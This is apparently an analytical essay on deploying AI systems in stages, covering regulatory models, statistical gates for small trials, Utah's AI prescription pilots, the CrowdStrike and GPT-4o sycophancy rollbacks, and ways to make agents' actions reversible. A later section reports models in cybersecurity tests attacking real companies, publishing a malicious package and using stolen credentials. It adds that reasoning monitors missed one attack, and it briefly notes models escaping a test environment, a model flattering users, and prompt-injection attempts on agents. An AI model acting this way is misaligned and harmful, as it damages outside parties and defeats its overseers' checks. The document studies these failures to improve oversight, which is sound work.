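*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses a more flexible assumption. A trial with enough users is certain to be informative. The chance that a smaller trial is informative equals its fraction of that number of users, raised to a power below 1. If the power is one half, a trial with a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50 percent chance of being informative, and a trial with 1 percent of them has a 10 percent chance. In the model, harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users, so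 the first users add the most to the chance of learning relative to the harm they cause.

They conclude that a regulator should either allow release or require a trial on a limited group, then use the trial's results to decide whether to permit wider release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to taxes because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else about the risks, and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. A developer who is sure no harm will occur does not expect to pay a tax on harm. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, which gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model, as a recent case of a company restricting its own release to learn.

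The commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) calls for more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause in development, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing lines of technology and finds that, in most scenarios, making firms liable after harm occurs works better than restrictions in advance. Because liability is a form of compensation, it suits uses where money can make up for most of the harm.

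Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model waiting and use together. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back, and that a regulator does not know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. A company that sees private signs of danger can still go slower than the cap. Some side effects appear only after a technology has both reached a certain scale and been in use for long enough, which is a good reason to limit its speed of growth as well as its final size.

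*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes a similar choice for a single firm. The firm can pay the unrecoverable cost of full deployment, run a pilot at limited cost, or wait. A pilot has value only if it makes the firm better at using the technology by the time it decides whether to deploy. It is useful to ask whether a proposed trial would do this, because a company that will deploy whatever happens only delays deployment by running a pilot.

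### The safest step or the most informative one

If people can take back either of two uses, they could begin with the safer one or with the one that will teach them more. Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland studied a version of this problem in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), which is about formerly communist countries introducing market reforms. A country that reforms gradually can stop after the first step, which is easier than undoing the whole package. That option is worth more when the outcome of the first step is more uncertain, so if two reforms have the same expected benefit, the country should start with the riskier one.

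Suppose a school district can introduce one AI system a year. A timetabling system would certainly bring a benefit of 1 a year. A system that marks weekly exercises has an equal chance of bringing a benefit of 5 a year or doing 3 a year of harm, and teachers who check its marks will know which by the end of its first year. In the first year, both systems bring an average benefit of 1. From the second year, the district keeps the marking system only if it works, so its average benefit rises to 2.5 a year.

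If the district starts with timetabling, it can expect a total of 6.5 over three years (1 in the first, 2 in the second and 3.5 in the third). If it starts with marking, it can expect 8 (1, 3.5 and 3.5). Starting with marking is better only because the district can drop a bad system sooner. If the district could not drop a bad system, or if the checks took three years, both orders would bring 5.

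The riskier use should come first only if people can reverse it and its results arrive soon. A new curriculum is more uncertain than a marking system, but the district would not see its results in time to learn from them. The organisation must also be able to bear the possible loss during the trial. Knight Capital found that an error can be very expensive even when it comes to light within an hour.

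Dewatripont and Roland also studied reforms that depend on each other, where a half-finished package may be worse than no reform. Most early uses of AI don't depend on each other in this way; a district can run a timetabling system without a marking system, for example. When one use does need another, as when an automated claims system needs an automated identity check, the planner has to rate and test the two together.

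### The order so far

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of where people have used AI agents first. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, that customers' agents made through the company's public programming interface. Nearly 50 percent of the calls were in software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

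This is roughly the order that follows from the models, but probably not because anyone planned it. Software engineers were the first to build these tools, and built them for their own work. As Anthropic notes, software is also easy to test and review, whereas checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance can take a lot of effort.

The figures have several weaknesses. They come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. A Claude model classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. The researchers could not always tell real actions from tests and simulations. Because they sampled single actions, jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file, count more than jobs with few. The share of agents that work on software could therefore be well below half.

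The 0.8 percent is also easy to misread. If that share of irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one. The spread is surely uneven, with some agents taking many and most taking none. An action labeled "reversible" may also have effects that nobody can undo. Some of the riskier activity in the sample involved retrieving patients' medical records, and nobody can make a person forget a record they should not have seen.

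Anthropic also found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They had stopped approving every step and instead watched the agent and intervened when needed. That can work well in programming, where a test soon exposes a bad change. But the same people may carry the habit into work where nothing prompts them to intervene, and their long success with software would then make them less careful in work that needs closer supervision.

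Newer figures don't settle whether agents are spreading to riskier work. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. According to the report, the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Coding, the first use, is growing quickly, but data from a programming tool can't show how fast the other uses are catching up. To find out whether the order is holding, someone would have to repeat the broader survey, preferably across several companies, and count deployments as well as actions.

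### The objection that easy goals will pull ahead

Software came first partly because its results are easy to check, but Christiano's 2019 essay gives a reason to worry about letting that decide the order. He contrasted goals that people can pursue by trial and error, such as reducing reported crime or persuading people, with the harder goals they care about, such as preventing crime or helping people find out what is true. AI will be better at the easy goals. If organisations also choose to use it for those goals first, the people pursuing them will get stronger every year, while those responsible for slow, hard-to-measure work will still have the old tools.

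Deploying AI first where errors show early and can be undone could cause harm that builds up over time, even if every deployment passed its own tests. A shop that uses AI to tune its advertising sees the effect on sales within hours and can undo any change. A public health department that tries to improve diets waits years for results, so it would get AI later. After a decade, the shop would be much better at selling sweets, while the department would not have improved at persuading people to eat fewer of them.

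Sales figures are only a proxy measure, which is part of the answer. Once the planner counts the advertising's effect on customers' health, feedback takes years and the advertising system no longer belongs near the front of the sequence. This only helps if someone insists on counting health effects, and the shop has no reason to. It also doesn't affect uses that are harmless and give quick feedback, which would still come before slower ones.

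The best reply is that giving AI the slow goals early would not advance them, because their main problem is a lack of good measures, which starting sooner does not fix. A developer who wants to train or test a system to improve diets, and who cannot wait ten years for results, has to use a quicker measure, such as what people say they ate. The system would then become good at changing what people say, which is the failure Christiano described.

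Quick uses can help to supply it, however. Software that AI agents write and repair can make it much cheaper to follow patients or former pupils for years, and a timetabling system can free staff from routine work to check results that nobody had time to check before. This won't happen by default, because an organisation that saves money on quick tasks will usually be tempted to spend it on more of them. The objection is therefore strongest against a planner who sets the order and does nothing more. A school district that automates its timetables could answer it by committing part of the savings, from the first year, to finding out how its former pupils are doing.

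## Widening one use in stages

When a use is next in the order, an organisation still has to decide how many people it should affect first and how long to wait before adding more. The school district's marking system can illustrate a staged rollout from start to finish.

The district first runs the new system alongside the old process. Teachers go on marking the weekly exercises, the AI system marks the same papers, and pupils see only the teachers' marks. Engineers call this shadow mode. It exposes crude faults, such as handwriting the system cannot read, at no risk to pupils. Where the two marks differ, someone has to find out which was right, because teachers make mistakes too. Even when they agree, both can be wrong if people follow the same mistaken rule as the system, as happened in many of Michigan's fraud cases.

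A shadow run can't show how people respond to a decision. Zillow could have measured its forecasting errors without buying a house, by recording the offers it would have made and comparing them with later sale prices. But it would not have learned which offers sellers would accept, and those are the ones that cost money. Agents are even harder to test this way, because if an agent's first action isn't carried out, nobody can know what it would have done next.

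The district then lets the system mark work for a small first group, perhaps two classes. The system has to do the real marking for this group, unlike Knight Capital's new code, which sat unused on the servers until the day it failed.

The next step is a waiting period at least as long as the feedback delay. It should start with the last case in the group. If classes join throughout a term and results take a term to arrive, almost none of the classes will have full results by the end of that term.

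The gate comes at the end of the wait, but the district should write down its conditions and who decides before the first group starts. The district might widen the use if teachers re-mark 500 papers without seeing the system's marks and disagree about fewer than ten. It might stop at once if a wrong mark puts any pupil in the wrong course. People who have worked on a project for a year can usually explain away a bad result, but this is harder if they have already agreed what counts as a bad result. Fixing the decision date also helps, because a team that checks every week and widens the use in the first good week gives a bad system many chances to pass by luck.

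If the system passes, the district adds more classes and waits again. If it fails, the district goes back to having teachers mark the work, a switch it should have rehearsed while only two classes depended on the system.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a system harms a proportion p of the people it deals with, and that the cases are independent. The chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance at 5 percent:

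(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 percent. In this sense, n clean cases exclude rates above 3/n at 95 percent confidence, but they don't show that the rate is zero.

To exclude a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, an organisation therefore needs 30,000 clean cases. At 1,000 cases a day, it can collect them in 30 days. If each result takes 90 days to arrive, it has to wait 120 days in all. A larger first stage hardly shortens that wait, and it can greatly increase the number of people at risk:

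| Cases per day | Days to reach 30,000 cases | Days until all their results are in | Cases decided by then if the system keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 390 | 39,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 120 | 120,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 93 | 930,000 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cases a day saves 27 days but exposes 810,000 more people to a system that hasn't yet passed its gate. The organisation can avoid the extra exposure by taking no new cases after the first 30,000 until the results are in.

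The same arithmetic helps to set the size of the next step. After n clean cases, the true rate of harmful events could still be almost 3/n. If the organisation doubles the total by adding another n cases, it should be ready for about three harmful events. If it multiplies the total by ten, it should be ready for about 27. Going from 100 cases to 100,000 takes ten doublings but only three tenfold steps. If results arrive in a day, doubling takes about a week longer. If they take 90 days, the waits add up to 900 days by doubling and 270 by tenfold steps, so the organisation has to choose between long delay and large risks.

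Requiring a trial with no harmful events can also reject good systems. A system that does harm once in 10,000 cases has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 without any, but a system ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. To reject fewer good systems, a planner can run about 47,400 cases and allow one harmful event, which still rules out a rate of 1 in 10,000 equally well. The planner has to choose these numbers before the trial starts, because a team that extends the trial whenever something goes wrong gives itself extra chances to pass.

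The count should include only cases in which someone would have noticed the harm. If half of all harms go unnoticed, the organisation needs 60,000 cases instead of 30,000. The cases must also come from the same version of the system, so a substantial update resets the count.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health, a company in Utah, announced in October 2026 that the state had authorised its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from approved treatments that patients put on their skin, and it does not handle severe acne.

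Under Nolla's plan, as ABC News reported in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. This stage lasts at least four weeks. The system then prescribes by itself for up to 500 patients, and for at least eight weeks a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a tenth of the prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a human. Before each reduction in oversight, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs on some details, with one physician approving the early prescriptions and more frequent reviews later. It gives the pilot's end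 date as 5 October 2027.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. Any change to the protocol needs the written consent of all parties, so Nolla can relax a gate's requirements only if the state agrees. The agreement also bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm that its system's outputs cause. Utah has suspended some of its rules for the pilot but does not endorse the technology.

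If a trial of 100 patients finds no harm, it rules out only harm rates above about 3 percent. A trial of 500 with no harm rules out only rates above about 0.6 percent, and at that rate 60 people would be harmed if 10,000 later used the app. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 90 percent chance of seeing no serious harm among 100 patients and a 61 percent chance among 500.

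Even these limits make the AI look safer than the evidence supports. While physicians approve every prescription, they catch some of its errors, so the absence of harm among those patients is partly due to them. The number of prescriptions they would have changed is better evidence about the system. If the full reviews end at the 500th patient, only 400 people will have received prescriptions that the system issued alone, and 400 cases without harm rule out only rates of harm above 0.75 percent.

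The 95 percent gate is also imprecise with so few patients. If each patient has one prescription, a system with a true agreement rate of 93 percent has a 29 percent chance of reaching 95 out of 100. A system with a true rate of 96 percent, about what Nolla says its system has achieved so far, has a 21 percent chance of falling short.

The pilot's choice of treatment is the better defence of it. Most mistakes with a skin cream cause mild harm that ends when the patient stops using it, so people might accept a harm rate of 0.6 percent. The same 500 clean cases would be a poor argument for letting the system prescribe a drug that can kill.

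Preset thresholds seem to have kept an earlier Utah pilot from advancing before it was ready. In the pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce required physicians to agree with the system in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, after which physicians would check monthly samples. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs* reports that in the early results, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the system's renewal decisions, or 97 percent once a second physician had reviewed them. Both figures are too low to pass, and the pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare described it in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. However, Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, and a company should not be the only judge of whether it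 has met the threshold for expanding.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to the whole design because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous" as a pilot advances. Any staged plan that saves physicians' time will have this effect, so such a plan should be judged by how much the remaining reviews can detect. If 2,000 people got prescriptions from Nolla in a month, a physician would check a sample of 200. Even if all 200 were sound, the sample would rule out only error rates above 1.5 percent for that month. The separate review of side effects helps with harms that patients report, but a patient who gets a useless cream may stop using it without reporting anything. A fixed minimum number of monthly reviews, based on the error rate the state wants to rule out, would be better than a fixed percentage.

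### Two updates that went out too soon

Staging takes the least effort when a fault is common and shows at once, as with an update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024. The company regularly sends its Falcon software, which protects computers from attack, small files that describe new threats. One of these files crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024).

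CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new file that made the software compare 21 pieces of information when it supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the last one, it read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Earlier files of this type had accepted any value in the last position, so the software had never needed to read it.

CrowdStrike (2024) said it had relied on tests from March, an automatic validator, and the success of earlier files, including three in April. But the validator had a bug, and none of the earlier files had tested the part that failed.

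A brief trial on a few machines would almost certainly have caught the fault. Even if the file had crashed only half of the computers that received it, the chance that none of ten test machines crashed would have been 1 in 1,024. A security company has reason to hurry, since its customers are exposed to a new attack until the update arrives, but an hour's trial would have reduced their protection only slightly. CrowdStrike then decided to release such updates in stages, starting with a small group, according to Tech Newsday's *Security vendor CrowdStrike issues an update from their initial post incident review* (2024).

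Rollback also failed for computers that kept crashing. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but these computers could not reliably receive the correction, and someone often had to delete the file by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99 percent of the affected type of software was online again, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A rollback plan should therefore work even when the system it repairs is down.

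OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users before releasing it. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the release, reports that automatic tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and that the small group liked the new version when staff compared their reactions with those of other users in an A/B test.

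Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, had said that the model felt slightly off. The company's release checks did not test for flattery, and it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the fault, because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had added a reward based on the same ratings. People tend to approve of a model that flatters them, so the fault raised the model's score in the test. A larger test group would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers were the only source of evidence that didn't depend on users' approval, and OpenAI had not decided beforehand how much weight to give their doubts.

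OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That was quick for a service with 500 million weekly users, but the rollback couldn't undo anything users had done on the model's advice over the weekend. If OpenAI had given the new version to only 1 percent of users during those days, it might still have noticed the problem, since much of the evidence came from what people said about the model rather than from the ratings.

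The company has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also plans an early test for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice faults that don't show up in ratings, though they are unlikely to resemble the people who turn to ChatGPT when they are lonely or upset.

### When a small stage reaches further than planned

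A stage limits harm only if it affects nobody outside the chosen group. Anthropic learned in 2026 that some of its tests had not met this condition. To measure how well its Claude models could attack computers, it asked them to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests.

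Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what followed. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used a password or similar credential from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

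Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of work, yet the earliest of these attacks went unnoticed from April until late July. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected them either. Anthropic looked only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment through an unknown security hole. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a trial of 500 would have had a 2 percent chance of including one. The first search had missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

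Anthropic at first regarded these cases as mostly operational failures, since the models had believed what Anthropic told them. In September 2026 it revised that view, finding that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

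Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had reasoned that nothing around it was real, and this reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A gate's stop condition should therefore rest where possible on records from outside the system, such as a log of its network connections, rather than on the system's own account of what it is doing.

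Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. This is normal in such tests, but it left the supposedly safest stage with the least protection. Before the first run, someone could have used an ordinary program to try to reach the internet from inside the test machines. Anthropic says that checking every route out and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Similarly, before an office lets an agent draft practice refunds in a copy of its accounts, someone should confirm that the copy cannot send money.

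### What small stages cannot show

Even a well-contained stage misses harms that appear only when many people use a system. A navigation app that sends one driver in a hundred down a quiet street saves those drivers time, but the street jams if the app sends everyone there. Testing the app on 1,000 drivers across the country would not reveal this, but testing it on 1,000 drivers in one small town might. To catch such harms, an organisation should concentrate a stage in one place and monitor the people who don't use the system as well as those who do.

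Concentrating a trial makes the cases less independent, so the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the harm rate that is too low. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each place and r measures how alike cases in the same place are, from 0 to 1. Suppose a trial has 3,000 patients in 30 clinics, with 100 in each, and r is 0.05. The trial is equivalent to about 500 independent cases, so a clean record excludes harm rates above 0.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent. An organisation concerned about both rare harms and harms from crowding may need two differently designed trials.

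Slow harms are the main worry about Utah's prescription renewals. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without a fresh assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replies that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase before it is sent. That review guards against dangerous renewals now, but it does not show whether patients will be on the right medicine two years from now, when physicians may be checking only samples.

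To find slow harms, an organisation has to keep tracking its earliest users after it widens the use, and keep a comparable group on the old process for as long as the harms might take to appear. Frequent updates make this difficult. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks. At that pace, a harm that takes 90 days to show would often appear after a new version had replaced the one that caused it. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If results take weeks or months, the organisation can keep some users on one version until the results arrive. If they take years, it will need proxy measures, with all their risks.

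Waiting for rare events to occur usually takes too long, but testers can sometimes collect examples of the dangerous situations and present them to the system. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask Nolla for acne treatment actually has another disease that looks like acne. The app would need about 300,000 patients to meet 300 of them, but testers could instead show it photographs of 300 such patients. If it referred all of them to a physician, the testers could rule out a miss rate above 1 percent among people with the disease, or about 1 in 100,000 among all patients. The result depends on the photographs resembling what real patients send, and the test covers only dangers that someone has thought of. For other dangers, the organisation has to limit the harm a single error can do, for example by making an agent's actions reversible or by having a person approve those that can't be reversed.

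An average can also look good because the trial included very few of the people at risk. If the face scan works badly on dark skin, and one patient in 50 has dark skin, the first 100 patients will include about two of them and the first 500 about ten. Even if none of these patients is harmed, two cases rule out only harm rates above 78 percent, and ten rule out only rates above 26 percent, so the overall limit of 0.6 percent can't be applied to them.

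The remedy is to recruit enough people from each group that might respond differently, and to set a separate gate for each group. Nolla could recruit more patients with dark skin while physicians still approve every prescription. If it later offered the app to teenagers, their first 100 prescriptions should also go through physicians, however many adults it had treated by then.

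## Making the actions of AI agents undoable

Deploying in small stages limits how many people a fault can reach, but an agent can do lasting damage with a single deletion, payment or email. Whether that action can be undone depends partly on how the agent's tools are built. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can't unsend a message. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, conclude that such actions become easier to undo only when someone changes the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving the irreversible steps to the end. An organisation that makes these changes can deploy some uses earlier.

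### Three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, whoever acted can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A log of every edit may meet the first condition, but the second fails if whoever made the edits lacks permission to change the file back. Deleting a public post that people have read doesn't meet the third, because they still know what it said.

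From these conditions they derive five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act:

| Class | What people can do afterwards | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
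| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Booking a hotel room that can be cancelled for a fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recover only with another person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Neither restore nor compensate | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never act without a person's authorisation |

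An action takes the class of its worst effect, and an unknown tool counts as R4 until someone classifies it. The class also depends on the circumstances. For example, in tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost text in a richer editor.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They put 62.1 percent in R0 and 21.5 percent in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half were R4. These are shares of tools rather than actions, and agents may rarely call the irreversible ones, as Anthropic's much lower figure for actions suggests.

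The labels are drafts that the authors wrote with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called restorable, but the review put only two tools in that class. Part of the disagreement is over whether an automatic notification to someone else counts as disclosure. Without an independent reviewer, nobody can tell which set of ratings is more accurate, so a planner should test a "restorable" label before relying on it.

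The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when a guard based on the classes would have stopped to ask a person. Some runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, and in 29 of them the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have asked before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. It caught the other 11 only because it treated a request for a web page as a possible leak once the agent had read other data.

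It wouldn't have saved people any time either. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 requests for approval, against 1,895 for the simple rule. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused, or what the agent would have done next.

### Undoing a change after others have built on it

Suppose an agent changes a price list at nine o'clock, after the system has saved a copy of the old version. At ten, a colleague adds a paragraph about delivery charges. At eleven, someone notices that the agent's prices are wrong and restores the saved copy. This brings back the old prices but deletes the colleague's paragraph, because the copy predates it.

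Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's mistake, using small text files. Restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight tests that included any. A more cautious rule, restoring a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did, kept the later work every time but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's change in the four tests where a colleague had edited a different paragraph. Where the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, it left the decision to a person.

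Databases have the same problem. If an agent creates a table and a colleague then adds a customer's details to it, dropping the table to undo the agent's work also deletes those details. The database then matches its state before the agent acted, so a test that compares only those two states would report a perfect restoration. The test must also check that later work has survived. The edits in the experiments were made one at a time in artificial files, so the results don't show how often such losses happen in practice or whether merging is safe when several people write at once.

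This is one reason people can recover less as time passes. One command may undo a change in the first minute, but a week later someone may have to reverse it by hand.

### The saga pattern

Many tasks given to AI agents run through systems that belong to several companies, and nobody has a saved copy of all those systems to restore. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed a similar problem in databases by proposing the saga, which divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

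A travel booking, with invented prices, shows how this works:

| Step | Compensating action | Cost of compensating |
|---|---|---|
| Book a flight for $400 | Cancel the flight | None |
| Book a hotel for $300 | Cancel the hotel | $40 fee |
| Book a car | Cancel the car | None |
| Email the itinerary to the traveller | None exists | |

The system books the flight and the hotel and logs both confirmation numbers. Then the car booking fails because no cars are left. The system uses the logged numbers to cancel the hotel, paying the $40 fee, and then the flight. The traveller has no trip but loses only $40, rather than $700 on bookings they can't use.

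The order of cancellation matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave the airline's passengers a discount, cancelling the flight first might raise the price of the room before the system could cancel it. Even if every cancellation succeeds, the system has compensated for the bookings but not exactly restored the earlier state, since the hotel may have turned another guest away while it held the room.

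A programmer who knows the steps in advance can write the compensating actions by hand. Agents choose their steps as they go, so newer systems assemble the saga while the agent works. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and pairs it with a call that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". After an error, the system tries again if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative and, as a last resort, undoes the logged calls in reverse order.

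In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers made the third booking fail. Their system succeeded in two of three runs, an earlier saga system in one, and ordinary agents in none. When the researchers switched to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the failures are worrying because the agent only had to cancel two flights. The researchers' system used a language model to work out which tools could undo the actions of others. A list written by the tools' developers should be more dependable.

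The system also treats a step as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action, so it could class a sent email as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating unknown tools as irreversible is much safer, though it interrupts people more often.

No compensating action can recall the itinerary, so the system should send it last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces this order outside the agent. It makes cancellable bookings at once but queues emails and money transfers until the rest of the task is ready to become final. The agent receives a notice that the message is queued and carries on. In a test, the system sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have. The protection fails if someone labels an irreversible tool as reversible, because tools with that label act immediately.

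Mohammadi and colleagues also ran a stress test on customer-service tasks for a shop, in which each tool call had a 30 percent chance of going wrong. Their system completed 57 percent of the tasks without duplicates or leftovers, while six alternatives completed between 0 and 7 percent. Returning the agent to a saved checkpoint and replaying its steps worked about as well, at 53 percent. However, this method can't take back an email that has already been sent.

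Some agents operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a system that marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and checks the screen to see what actually changed. It restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents without a restore command failed in all their trials, three for one and five for the other. Over the full set of 36 tasks, the extra checking made the system take about 2.2 times as long as the ordinary agent that acted directly on what was on the screen, and about three times as long as the one that planned first.

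### When the agent doesn't know what it did

A saga can compensate only for the steps in its log, and the log can be wrong. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 to renew a subscription. The payment company takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees an error. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice, but if it gives up, the seller's records will show no payment.

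*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a lost confirmation on 12 tasks by running each trial with and without the fault. Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of the trials without it. Where they could do the task without the fault, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7 percent of the time. Agents that simply tried again caused duplicates in 53 percent of trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap.

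The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. On the three tasks whose servers supported these keys, the agents recovered every time without duplicates. Most of the other servers had no such protection, so recovery across all the tasks rose only from 43 to 53 percent, and it is statistically uncertain whether that gain would hold more widely. An agent's developer can attach a key to every request, but the key works only if the company that runs the server supports it.

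Resetting an agent can also cause duplicate payments, because it may lose its record of having paid when it returns to an earlier checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them.

Agents that keep memories for weeks are even harder to roll back. Suppose an assistant stores the wrong bank details for a supplier in March and someone notices in May. Correcting the details is quick, but the organisation must also find every payment, message and summary that relied on them. It needs a record of which stored facts led to which actions to do that.

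Few researchers have worked on making agents' actions undoable. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents with persistent memory. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information but only 27 with any form of rollback, the rarest capability in the survey. Some of the 27 describe systems that can only restore a stored fact, so even fewer cover undoing effects in the outside world. The survey covers published research and is not exhaustive, so it may have missed better tools that companies have.

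### How PocketOS lost its database and got it back

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

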